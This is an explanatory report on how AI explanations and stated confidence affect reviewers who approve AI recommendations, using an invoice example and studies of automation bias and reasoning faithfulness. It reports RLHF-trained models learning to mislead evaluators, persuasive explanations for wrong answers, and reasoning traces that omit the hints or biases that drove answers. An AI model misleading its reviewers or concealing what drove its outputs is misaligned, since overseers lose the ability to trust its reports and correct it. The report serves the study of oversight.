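# AI explanations and stated confidence as evidence in human approval decisions

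## What a reviewer sees and what a reviewer has to decide

Human approval is a safeguard that requires a person to accept an AI system's proposed decision or action before it takes effect. Doctors confirm or overrule a suggested diagnosis, accountants release payments, and programmers decide whether a coding agent (a program that carries out software tasks step by step on its own) may run its next command. The European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents now ask users for approval while they work, which makes those users overseers as well. In this report, the reviewer is the person who can accept or reject what the AI system proposes.

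In a single approval, the system takes in a case and recommends an action, such as paying an invoice. The reviewer usually also sees an explanation, which covers any text or images the system gives as its reasons, including a displayed trace of its reasoning or a summary of that trace. Sometimes there is also a stated confidence, either a number such as 97% or a phrase such as "almost certain". All of this comes from the system whose output is in doubt. The reviewer then accepts, rejects or investigates. Investigating means opening the purchase order, ringing the supplier or adding up the column again. It takes time, and the reviewer still has to accept or reject afterwards.

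### Four ways an approval can turn out

Suppose an assistant recommends paying all of 1,000 supplier invoices, but the company should not pay 50 of them because they are duplicates, bills for goods that never arrived or, in one or two cases, fraudulent. The reviewer does not know which 50 recommendations are wrong. Each invoice has four possible outcomes: the reviewer approves a correct recommendation, rejects a correct one, approves a wrong one, or rejects a wrong one.

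| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** (950 invoices) | Appropriate reliance: the company pays what it owes | Underreliance: the company withholds money it owes |
| **Recommendation wrong** (50 invoices) | Overreliance: the company pays what it does not owe | Appropriate reliance: the reviewer stops a bad payment |

Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 10 of them scored participants in roughly this way. Another 10 used a stricter test, which checks whether the person sided with whichever was right when the person and the system disagreed. The stricter test exists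 because the table counts lucky decisions as appropriate. Someone who approves all 1,000 invoices unread is scored as relying appropriately on 950 of them.

That reviewer is right 95% of the time but catches none of the bad invoices. A colleague who investigates might stop 40 of the 50 bad invoices but wrongly hold back 60 good ones. That colleague makes 70 mistakes and is right 93% of the time, which is less accurate than the reviewer who read nothing. Most companies would still prefer the colleague, because a late payment means an apology and some interest, while a fraudulent one loses the whole sum. Accuracy misses this difference because it counts both kinds of error equally.

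### Why agreement and trust are poor measures

Organisations often judge reviewers by how often they agree with the assistant. This figure is easy to collect but is a poor measure of how well they review. Suppose two reviewers each reject 50 of the 1,000 invoices, and both agree with the assistant on 95% of cases. One rejects the 50 bad invoices and is right every time. The other rejects 50 good ones, pays all the bad ones, and is right 90% of the time.

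The gap between the lowest and highest possible final accuracy widens as the system gets worse. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the system is right two times in three and a person follows it two times in three, so the final decisions can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct. More generally, suppose a system choosing between two options is right in a share *a* of cases and the reviewer accepts a share *r* of its recommendations. If *a* + *r* is at least 1, final accuracy lies between *a* + *r* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *r*|. Where it falls in that range depends on which recommendations the reviewer rejects, and the agreement rate does not show this.

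Some agreement with the AI is coincidence, because the reviewer would have paid the invoice anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own choice, so reliance is undefined when the two match. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer.

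*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent set of such figures, pooling 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, so they were only somewhat able to tell good advice from bad. The main failure was underreliance, which doesn't fit the common picture of the human reviewer as a rubber stamp. But these people had already committed to an answer. A reviewer who opens a queue of recommended payments usually hasn't, so I expect the balance of errors to be different there.

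Reviewers' stated trust in a system is also not enough to show how much they rely on it, or whether they should. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-rated trust correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation, and following advice is only desirable when the advice is right. Students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI answers, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, but they still relied on them heavily, largely because the tools were easy to reach and nobody saw them ask.

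*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured the same split. Students discussed five science and reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, and they learned the correct answer after each conversation. In one group of 37, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them adopted its answer in the fifth conversation, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The ratings were somewhat informative, since students whose assistant had been right all four times rated it 4.1. Each student had also felt unsure about the fifth question, which makes people easier to persuade. Even so, a manager who read only the questionnaires would have concluded that the students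 given wrong answers were wary of the assistant.

### Confidence, explanation and correctness

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. Success depends on whether such cues are available and whether the overseer can notice them and tell them apart. Stated confidence could be such a cue, and how good a cue it is depends on two separate properties.

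Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of recommendations that are right. If an assistant is perfectly calibrated, 90% of the recommendations it gives 90% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right recommendations from wrong ones. An assistant that attaches 95% to all of the 1,000 invoices is perfectly calibrated, because 950 of the recommendations are right, but it doesn't help the reviewer find the other 50. An assistant that attaches 99% to every good invoice and 90% to every bad one is badly calibrated, because none of its recommendations at 90% are right, but a reviewer who noticed the pattern could stop every bad payment.

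Explanations call for a similar separation, between three properties that a reader easily runs together.

- **Correctness** belongs to the recommendation. If the company settled this bill last month, "pay" is wrong, whatever reasons come with it.
- **Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. "The amount matches the purchase order and this supplier bills us monthly" reads well beside a valid invoice and equally well beside a duplicate.
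- **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's answer. Suppose the assistant cites the matching amount, but would have recommended payment for any amount because the supplier's name was familiar. The explanation is unfaithful, even if the invoice happens to be valid.

An agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and Mitchell and colleagues list this among the ways agents mislead their users. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If the assistant recommended approval because the supplier's name was familiar and said so, its explanation would be faithful but not at all plausible. It would still help the reviewer by showing that nobody had checked the amount.

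### From cockpit alarms to written arguments

Researchers found these problems in control rooms and cockpits long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process control, observed that an operator usually has to take over from an automatic system after something has gone wrong. This calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Automation tends to have the opposite effect, because someone who only watches a machine gets little practice at running the process.

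The term automation bias comes from aviation and means the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly computerised aircraft and described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Paying a bad invoice on the assistant's recommendation is a commission error.

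Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment similar to the invoice example. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks with 100 events that required a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Over all 100 events, the aided group did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. But the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the students without an aid missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

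In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on the display reduced either kind of error. Teaching people about the two errors beforehand cut the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change omissions. Professional pilots did no better. In simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they had heard a reminder that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

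The bias also occurs with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and its size appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. A pilot could check a fire message of a few words against separate cockpit instruments, but a language model produces open-ended text, for which, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, there is often no single correct answer to compare. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies another difference from older automated advice, which is that fluent explanations accompany a language model's advice and raise its credibility. In the studies that Mitchell and colleagues survey, users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A statement that the amount matches the purchase order feels like a gauge reading to an accountant, even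 though the accountant has not yet looked at the purchase order.

Prose also seems to make an answer more persuasive. Jones and colleagues found that full conversations swayed people substantially more than a hint that only named an answer. In another of their experiments, language models persuaded participants in 83% of conversations, while human advisers with the same instructions did so in 65%. The models' messages were about four times as long. These models were instructed to persuade, unlike an invoice assistant, so the effect may not be the same size in ordinary approval work.

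## Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right

A convincing explanation is evidence for a recommendation only so far as right recommendations come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. If both come with them equally often, a reviewer who reads one knows no more than before, however good the prose is. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how often a sign appears when a claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the sign by this ratio gives the odds after it:

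odds of "right" after reading = odds of "right" before reading × P(convincing | right) ÷ P(convincing | wrong)

P(convincing | right) is the share of right recommendations whose explanations convince the reviewer, and P(convincing | wrong) is the corresponding share for wrong recommendations.

Of the 1,000 supplier invoices in the earlier example, the company should pay 950, so the odds that a recommendation to pay is right are 19 to 1 before the reviewer reads anything. If the explanation convinces the reviewer for 90% of the good invoices and 80% of the bad ones, the reviewer is convinced about 855 good invoices and 40 bad ones. Of those 895 invoices, 4.5% are bad, compared with 5% before reading. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so a convincing explanation raises the odds from 19 to 1 to about 21 to 1.

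Now suppose the reviewer instead matches each invoice against the delivery records and the list of past payments, and this check passes 90% of the good invoices and 20% of the bad ones. Of the 865 invoices that pass, 10 are bad, or 1.2%. The ratio is 4.5, and the odds that a passing invoice is good rise to about 86 to 1. The check and the explanation pass the same share of good invoices, so the whole difference comes from the share of bad ones they pass. Reviewers seldom see how many bad invoices come with good explanations, because a bad invoice with a good explanation looks just like a good invoice.

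An unconvincing explanation is somewhat more useful as evidence. In the same example, the reviewer finds the explanations unconvincing for 95 good invoices and 10 bad ones, so 9.5% of these invoices are bad, nearly twice the starting rate. That justifies a further check, but rejecting them all would hold up 95 valid payments to stop 10 bad ones. Better writing can remove even this signal. If the assistant's explanations convinced the reviewer for 99% of good invoices and 98% of bad ones, the ratio would be 1.01.

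### Why wrong answers get good explanations

The percentages above are invented, but there is good reason to expect the two shares to be close. A language model writes by continuing the text it already has. If a reviewer asks an assistant why it recommended payment, the recommendation is part of that text, and a case for payment fits best after it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's explanation comes from the same process as its answer, and that the model has no access to information about how that process ran.

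Reasoning that a model writes before its answer fits the answer just as closely. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on questions about spatial relations in images. The written reasoning agreed with the model's answer at least 99% of the time, even after the researchers removed its stated conclusion. But when the models answered the harder set of questions directly, they were right only 60.1% to 96.7% of the time. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasons lead to the recommendation will nearly always find that they do.

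*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell what influenced them. Two Qwen models judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, after the user had given an opinion. The researchers sampled answers with and without that opinion to establish whether it had mattered, and separately asked each model whether its answer would change if the opinion were removed. Qwen3-8B answered yes in every case and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did, so neither model's replies helped distinguish cases where the opinion had mattered from cases where it hadn't.

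After training on the results of similar experiments, the smaller model did much better, answering yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. But in a further test, a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model has inside knowledge of itself. A model's account of why it answered as it did may be closer to an outsider's informed guess than to a first-hand report.

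Models can also write explanations that make wrong answers look right. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) call this adversarial helpfulness in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, picked a second-best answer to each, and told language models to convince an audience that it was correct. People rated how convincing the answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating by 0.57, from 2.96 to 3.53. Explanations from Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10.

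The same readers gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. Most of the individual statements seemed true to them, but the problem was which statements the model included. For example, one question asked what governments sometimes have too much of, and GPT-3.5 was asked to defend the answer "trouble". It wrote that governments face many issues and conflicts, which is hard to dispute but doesn't show that "trouble" is the best of the five options. An automated classifier found selective use of evidence in at least two thirds of the explanations for these questions.

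This experiment shows that models can write such explanations, not that they usually do. The models had instructions to persuade, and the wrong answers were only slightly worse than the right ones. Ajwani and colleagues also did not measure how much explanations helped right answers, so their figures give only half of a likelihood ratio. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) adds evidence from 3,000 human ratings of 200 question-and-answer pairs. Reading a model's argument for or against an answer changed how plausible people found it, and the arguments could steer them towards implausible answers. These were commonsense questions, on which the readers hardly needed a model's help.

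Fluency is a better sign of knowledge in people than in language models. An accountant who explains in detail why an invoice is valid has usually opened the file, since someone who hasn't would hesitate or get the details wrong, and reading the file is often easier than faking it. A language model can write an equally smooth paragraph about an invoice it has misread. The difference is one of degree, though, because colleagues also sometimes make up the reasons for their own decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that experimenters had secretly switched.

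### What training for approval does

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the people judging can't tell convincing arguments for wrong answers from convincing arguments for right ones, the training rewards both.

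Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. They had 35 people judge answers to questions about long reading passages and 10 students judge computer programs. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and the evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Each group judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

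After training, evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgments of answers with arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
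| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these settings, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than random guessing between the two answers. They had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which an evaluator could spot without opening the passage. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Because wrong answers no longer came with such obvious contradictions, a coherent argument became weaker evidence that the answer was right. Errors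 in the programs also became harder to spot, because the code was harder to read and passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

These models had only 7 billion parameters each, and the programming reward deliberately imitated a hasty human tester, so the result is not an estimate for the assistants of 2026. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of predicted approval. Those models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which indicates that the approval reward caused the problem.

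Rewarding a model for correct answers does not by itself make its explanations faithful. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in work by Chen and colleagues (2025), this kind of training improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints to earn its reward, its explanations included this less than 2% of the time.

Prompting can also make a model's explanations more plausible but less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. If the decision stays the same after the edit, the explanation was wrong about what mattered. Larger models did better on this test. Guiding models with a rationale in the prompt made their edits smaller and closer to the evidence that people would cite, but the edits changed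 the models' decisions less often. A reader would probably have preferred these less faithful explanations to the ones produced without a rationale.

### What explanations leave out

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking the model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint presumably made the difference, and a faithful explanation should include it. As Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used this approach and found that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in the step-by-step reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in the reasoning 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39%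 for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third looked like a leaked answer key. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the cases that Young assessed for faithfulness. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest for the supposed earlier answer, at 35.5%.

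The explanations reviewers see may be worse than these averages suggest. Young also searched the reasoning traces and the final answers separately for words associated with each hint. By this rough count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A company that shows its reviewers only the final answer and the reasons it lists would therefore withhold much of the information in the trace.

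The exact percentages deserve little weight. A different method of scoring the same responses gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6%, and for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in Chen's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also ran each question only once with each hint. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models can give different answers to the same prompt, or change an answer when someone removes a comma, so a few of the switches may have been unrelated to the hint. These doubts don't affect the finding that none of the 12 models acknowledged the hints every time.

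An assistant that processes invoices will often retrieve documents containing misleading cues, such as an email in which the supplier claims that a manager has already approved the bill. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a related situation in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models questions that invite an opinion and included signs of the user's own leanings, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails or browsing history.

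The researchers counted answers that followed the user's leaning even though the reasoning recorded no decision to do so. For every model, such answers were more common when the cue came through the tool than when it came in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because such answers became more common when the cue was in the user's message. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment measures only faithfulness, but it suggests that Young's planted hints may have been an easy case.

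Both experiments used artificial cues, but hidden influences also appear in simulations of ordinary decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It changed one attribute of an application at a time and checked whether the decision changed, and whether the reasoning cited that attribute. Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in either case. In the rejection, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

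A loan officer who saw only one of these explanations would have read a relevant argument about debt with accurate figures. The officer would have to compare both to see that the debt ratio did not decide the outcome. Such influences were fairly small. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and the effects reported for hiring were between about 3 and 5 points. Most decisions were the same either way, so these results don't show that the reasons given are usually false. But when religion did change the outcome, the model cited it in only 12.4% of its responses.

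A model's answer can have a cause that no reader would think to ask about. Karvonen and colleagues examined unexpected behaviour in ordinary user conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated which numbers a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the calculation unchanged, it made the error once in 30. The familiar names had apparently caused the error. Finding this out took a series of experiments. Even after such experiments, the researchers consider many of the explanations they collected partly incorrect.

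### When faithful reasoning exposes an error

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can accompany a wrong recommendation, because it describes how the system reached its answer, and the system may have reached it badly. Suppose the assistant recommends paying an invoice because the invoice number does not appear in the payment records, and says so. If the supplier has sent last month's bill again under a new number, the explanation is faithful and true, but the company will pay twice if it follows the recommendation. Or suppose the assistant misreads a scanned total of £41,000 as £4,100 and faithfully reports that £4,100 matches the purchase order. A reviewer who read that explanation without looking at the scan would have no reason to suspect the error.

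Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply that faithful reasoning at least lets a competent reader find the system's errors. An experienced accountant who knows that this supplier renumbers its reminders would see that a new number proves nothing. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a medical example, in which technical language may impress a lay reader but a doctor recognises the flawed reasoning. They suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to examine critically. In the case of Young's leaked answer keys, even a reader who doesn't know the subject knows not to trust the answer after learning that the model chose it because a tag in the question listed it as correct.

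How much faithful explanations help depends on how many errors they make visible and how many of those the reviewer notices. Suppose every explanation in the invoice example were faithful, the text showed the flaw in 30 of the 50 bad recommendations, and the reviewer noticed 20 of them. The reviewer would still approve the remaining 30 bad invoices. If the explanations for good invoices convinced the reviewer 90% of the time, as before, 3.4% of the approved invoices would be bad. That is lower than the earlier 4.5% but much higher than the 1.2% from checking against company records. To match that check by reading alone, the reviewer would have to notice the flaw in 40 of the 50 bad recommendations, but only 30 show it.

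The reply is therefore strongest for errors of inference, where the premises are stated but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Ajwani and colleagues found it almost impossible, for people or models, to write a sufficiently logical argument that one sentence contradicts another when the first follows from the second, so they left such cases out of their experiment. Some wrong answers are hard to defend to a reader who knows the subject. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning traces can remain useful for monitoring even when they omit part of what drove the model, as long as what they contain tends to reveal bad behaviour.

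The reader also needs enough time to check the explanation, and a busy reviewer may not make the effort. Wen and colleagues gave experienced readers the passage and three minutes to check each answer, and the readers still approved most of the wrong answers from the RLHF-trained model. If a premise is wrong, careful reading is not enough, and the reviewer has to compare the explanation with something the assistant did not write, such as the scan, the delivery note or last month's bank statement.

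## What explanations do to the people who judge AI answers

To measure an explanation's effect, researchers show an AI's answers to several groups of people, vary the explanation, and compare how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. If an explanation raises acceptance of both equally, it has persuaded people without making their approval a better sign that an answer is right.

In 2021, before chatbots were common, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the AI was right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that research of that period dealt with structured explanations, such as heat maps over an image or importance scores for each input. They also cite later work on explanations in prose. Kim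 and colleagues (2025) found that language models' explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, although showing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

### Readers who cannot solve the problem themselves

People who can work out the answer themselves may ignore the explanation, so testing them may show little about its effect. Palod and colleagues therefore looked for readers who could follow a scientific argument but probably couldn't solve the problem. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four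 wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

The study had five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the problem and the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of that trace by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth read an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments afterwards.

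| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The share of wrong answers accepted can also be worked out from two other measures that Palod and colleagues report. These are precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. When half the answers are wrong,

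share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

This gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for the two-sided one. The small differences from the table don't change the order of the best and worst groups.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive without being informative, and that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker claim. People who read the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost the same share of the wrong ones. Both the trace group and the two-sided group were 60.4% accurate overall. The summary group also accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than the group without an explanation.

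The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. It was 41.9% with the trace, 43.6% with the summary, 43.9% with the one-sided argument and 40.9% with the two-sided one. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They attribute the high figure for the answer alone to how little these participants knew about the problems.

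Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. Two groups of that size can easily differ by 14 points by chance, and the real margin is wider because each person made several judgments. The two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 points, which justifies a larger trial but not yet a redesign of an approval screen. Even taken at face value, the judgments were poor. Readers were 1.11 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one with no explanation, 1.39 times with the trace and 1.44 times with the two-sided arguments. A manager would have learned little from any group's approval.

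The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument was rated helpful in 83.0% of responses, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided arguments, 64.0% for the summary and 56.5% for the trace. But R1 had produced the answers and V3 had written the arguments, so the one-sided argument could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer. Participants also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw the one-sided argument.

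Readers accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct less often with helpful traces (55.8%) than with unhelpful ones (66.7%). Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a modest warning sign. This fits the earlier point that an unconvincing explanation can be better evidence than a convincing one.

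Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or could not solve the problem. On problems they said they could not solve, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with the one-sided argument, 56.7% with the two-sided arguments, 57.0% with the summary and 58.9% with the trace. On problems they said they knew, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and between 61.5% and 79.2% with an explanation. The samples are small, since each group's roughly 200 judgments are split three ways, but there is no sign here that explanations did the most harm on problems participants said they could not solve.

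### Lay people with a mostly accurate AI

The researchers in that experiment selected R1's answers so that half were wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested lay people with a more reliable system. Each of their 623 participants looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The researchers compared people's accuracy with and without the AI's help.

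All participants received the AI's prediction, which was presented in four ways. The basic version added only the system's confidence. A second version also included a heat map of the image areas that influenced the prediction, and a third included similar images with the same diagnosis. In the fourth, a language model gave reasons for the prediction in plain words.

That model was GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V received the image and the classifier's verdict. Its instructions were to explain the verdict to a lay person in short bullet points, list only criteria it was certain of, and say nothing else. These instructions did not allow it to object when the classifier was wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have made its tone more confident.

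| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The four versions rank in the same order in every column. Versions that made people follow the AI more when it was right also made them follow it more when it was wrong, and written reasons had the largest effect in both cases. Xu and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, the loss was 4.8 points greater with written reasons than with the basic version (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

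People had more room to move towards the AI's errors than towards its correct predictions, so the larger figure for errors in the table (21.1, against 13.4) doesn't show that they found the errors more convincing. On a question with two options, someone who is right 70% of the time unaided already agrees with the AI on about 70% of the cases it gets right, but on only about 30% of those it gets wrong. Advice can therefore raise that person's agreement by at most about 30 points on the correct predictions and about 70 on the wrong ones.

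Written reasons gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. With an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, they would have done worse than the prediction alone, assuming people reacted in the same way. The AI's help mostly made participants less likely to mistake harmless moles for melanoma. It raised accuracy by 11.1 points on ordinary moles and 6.1 points overall. Half the images were melanomas, so these figures imply a gain of only about 1 point in detecting melanoma.

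Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right, the advantage of written reasons over heat maps and similar images was greatest among low-rated explanations. In other words, poor reasons worked nearly as well on these readers as good ones. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

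In one of the misleading cases, the classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. GPT-4V justified the label with the checklist that doctors use for melanoma, pointing out that one half of the mole did not match the other. The participants had learned the same checklist in a tutorial beforehand. The mole did look somewhat uneven, so a participant who compared the explanation with the picture would have found support for it. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented signs. More often it cited features that were only partly present or hard to see, and lay people could not judge how much these mattered.

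*Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The main figures appear unchanged, since DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives 13.4, 21.1 and 14.6 points for the published version, the same as in the preprint.

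### Readers with professional training

The second part of the dermatology study gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, with no list of options. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points when they had its help. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

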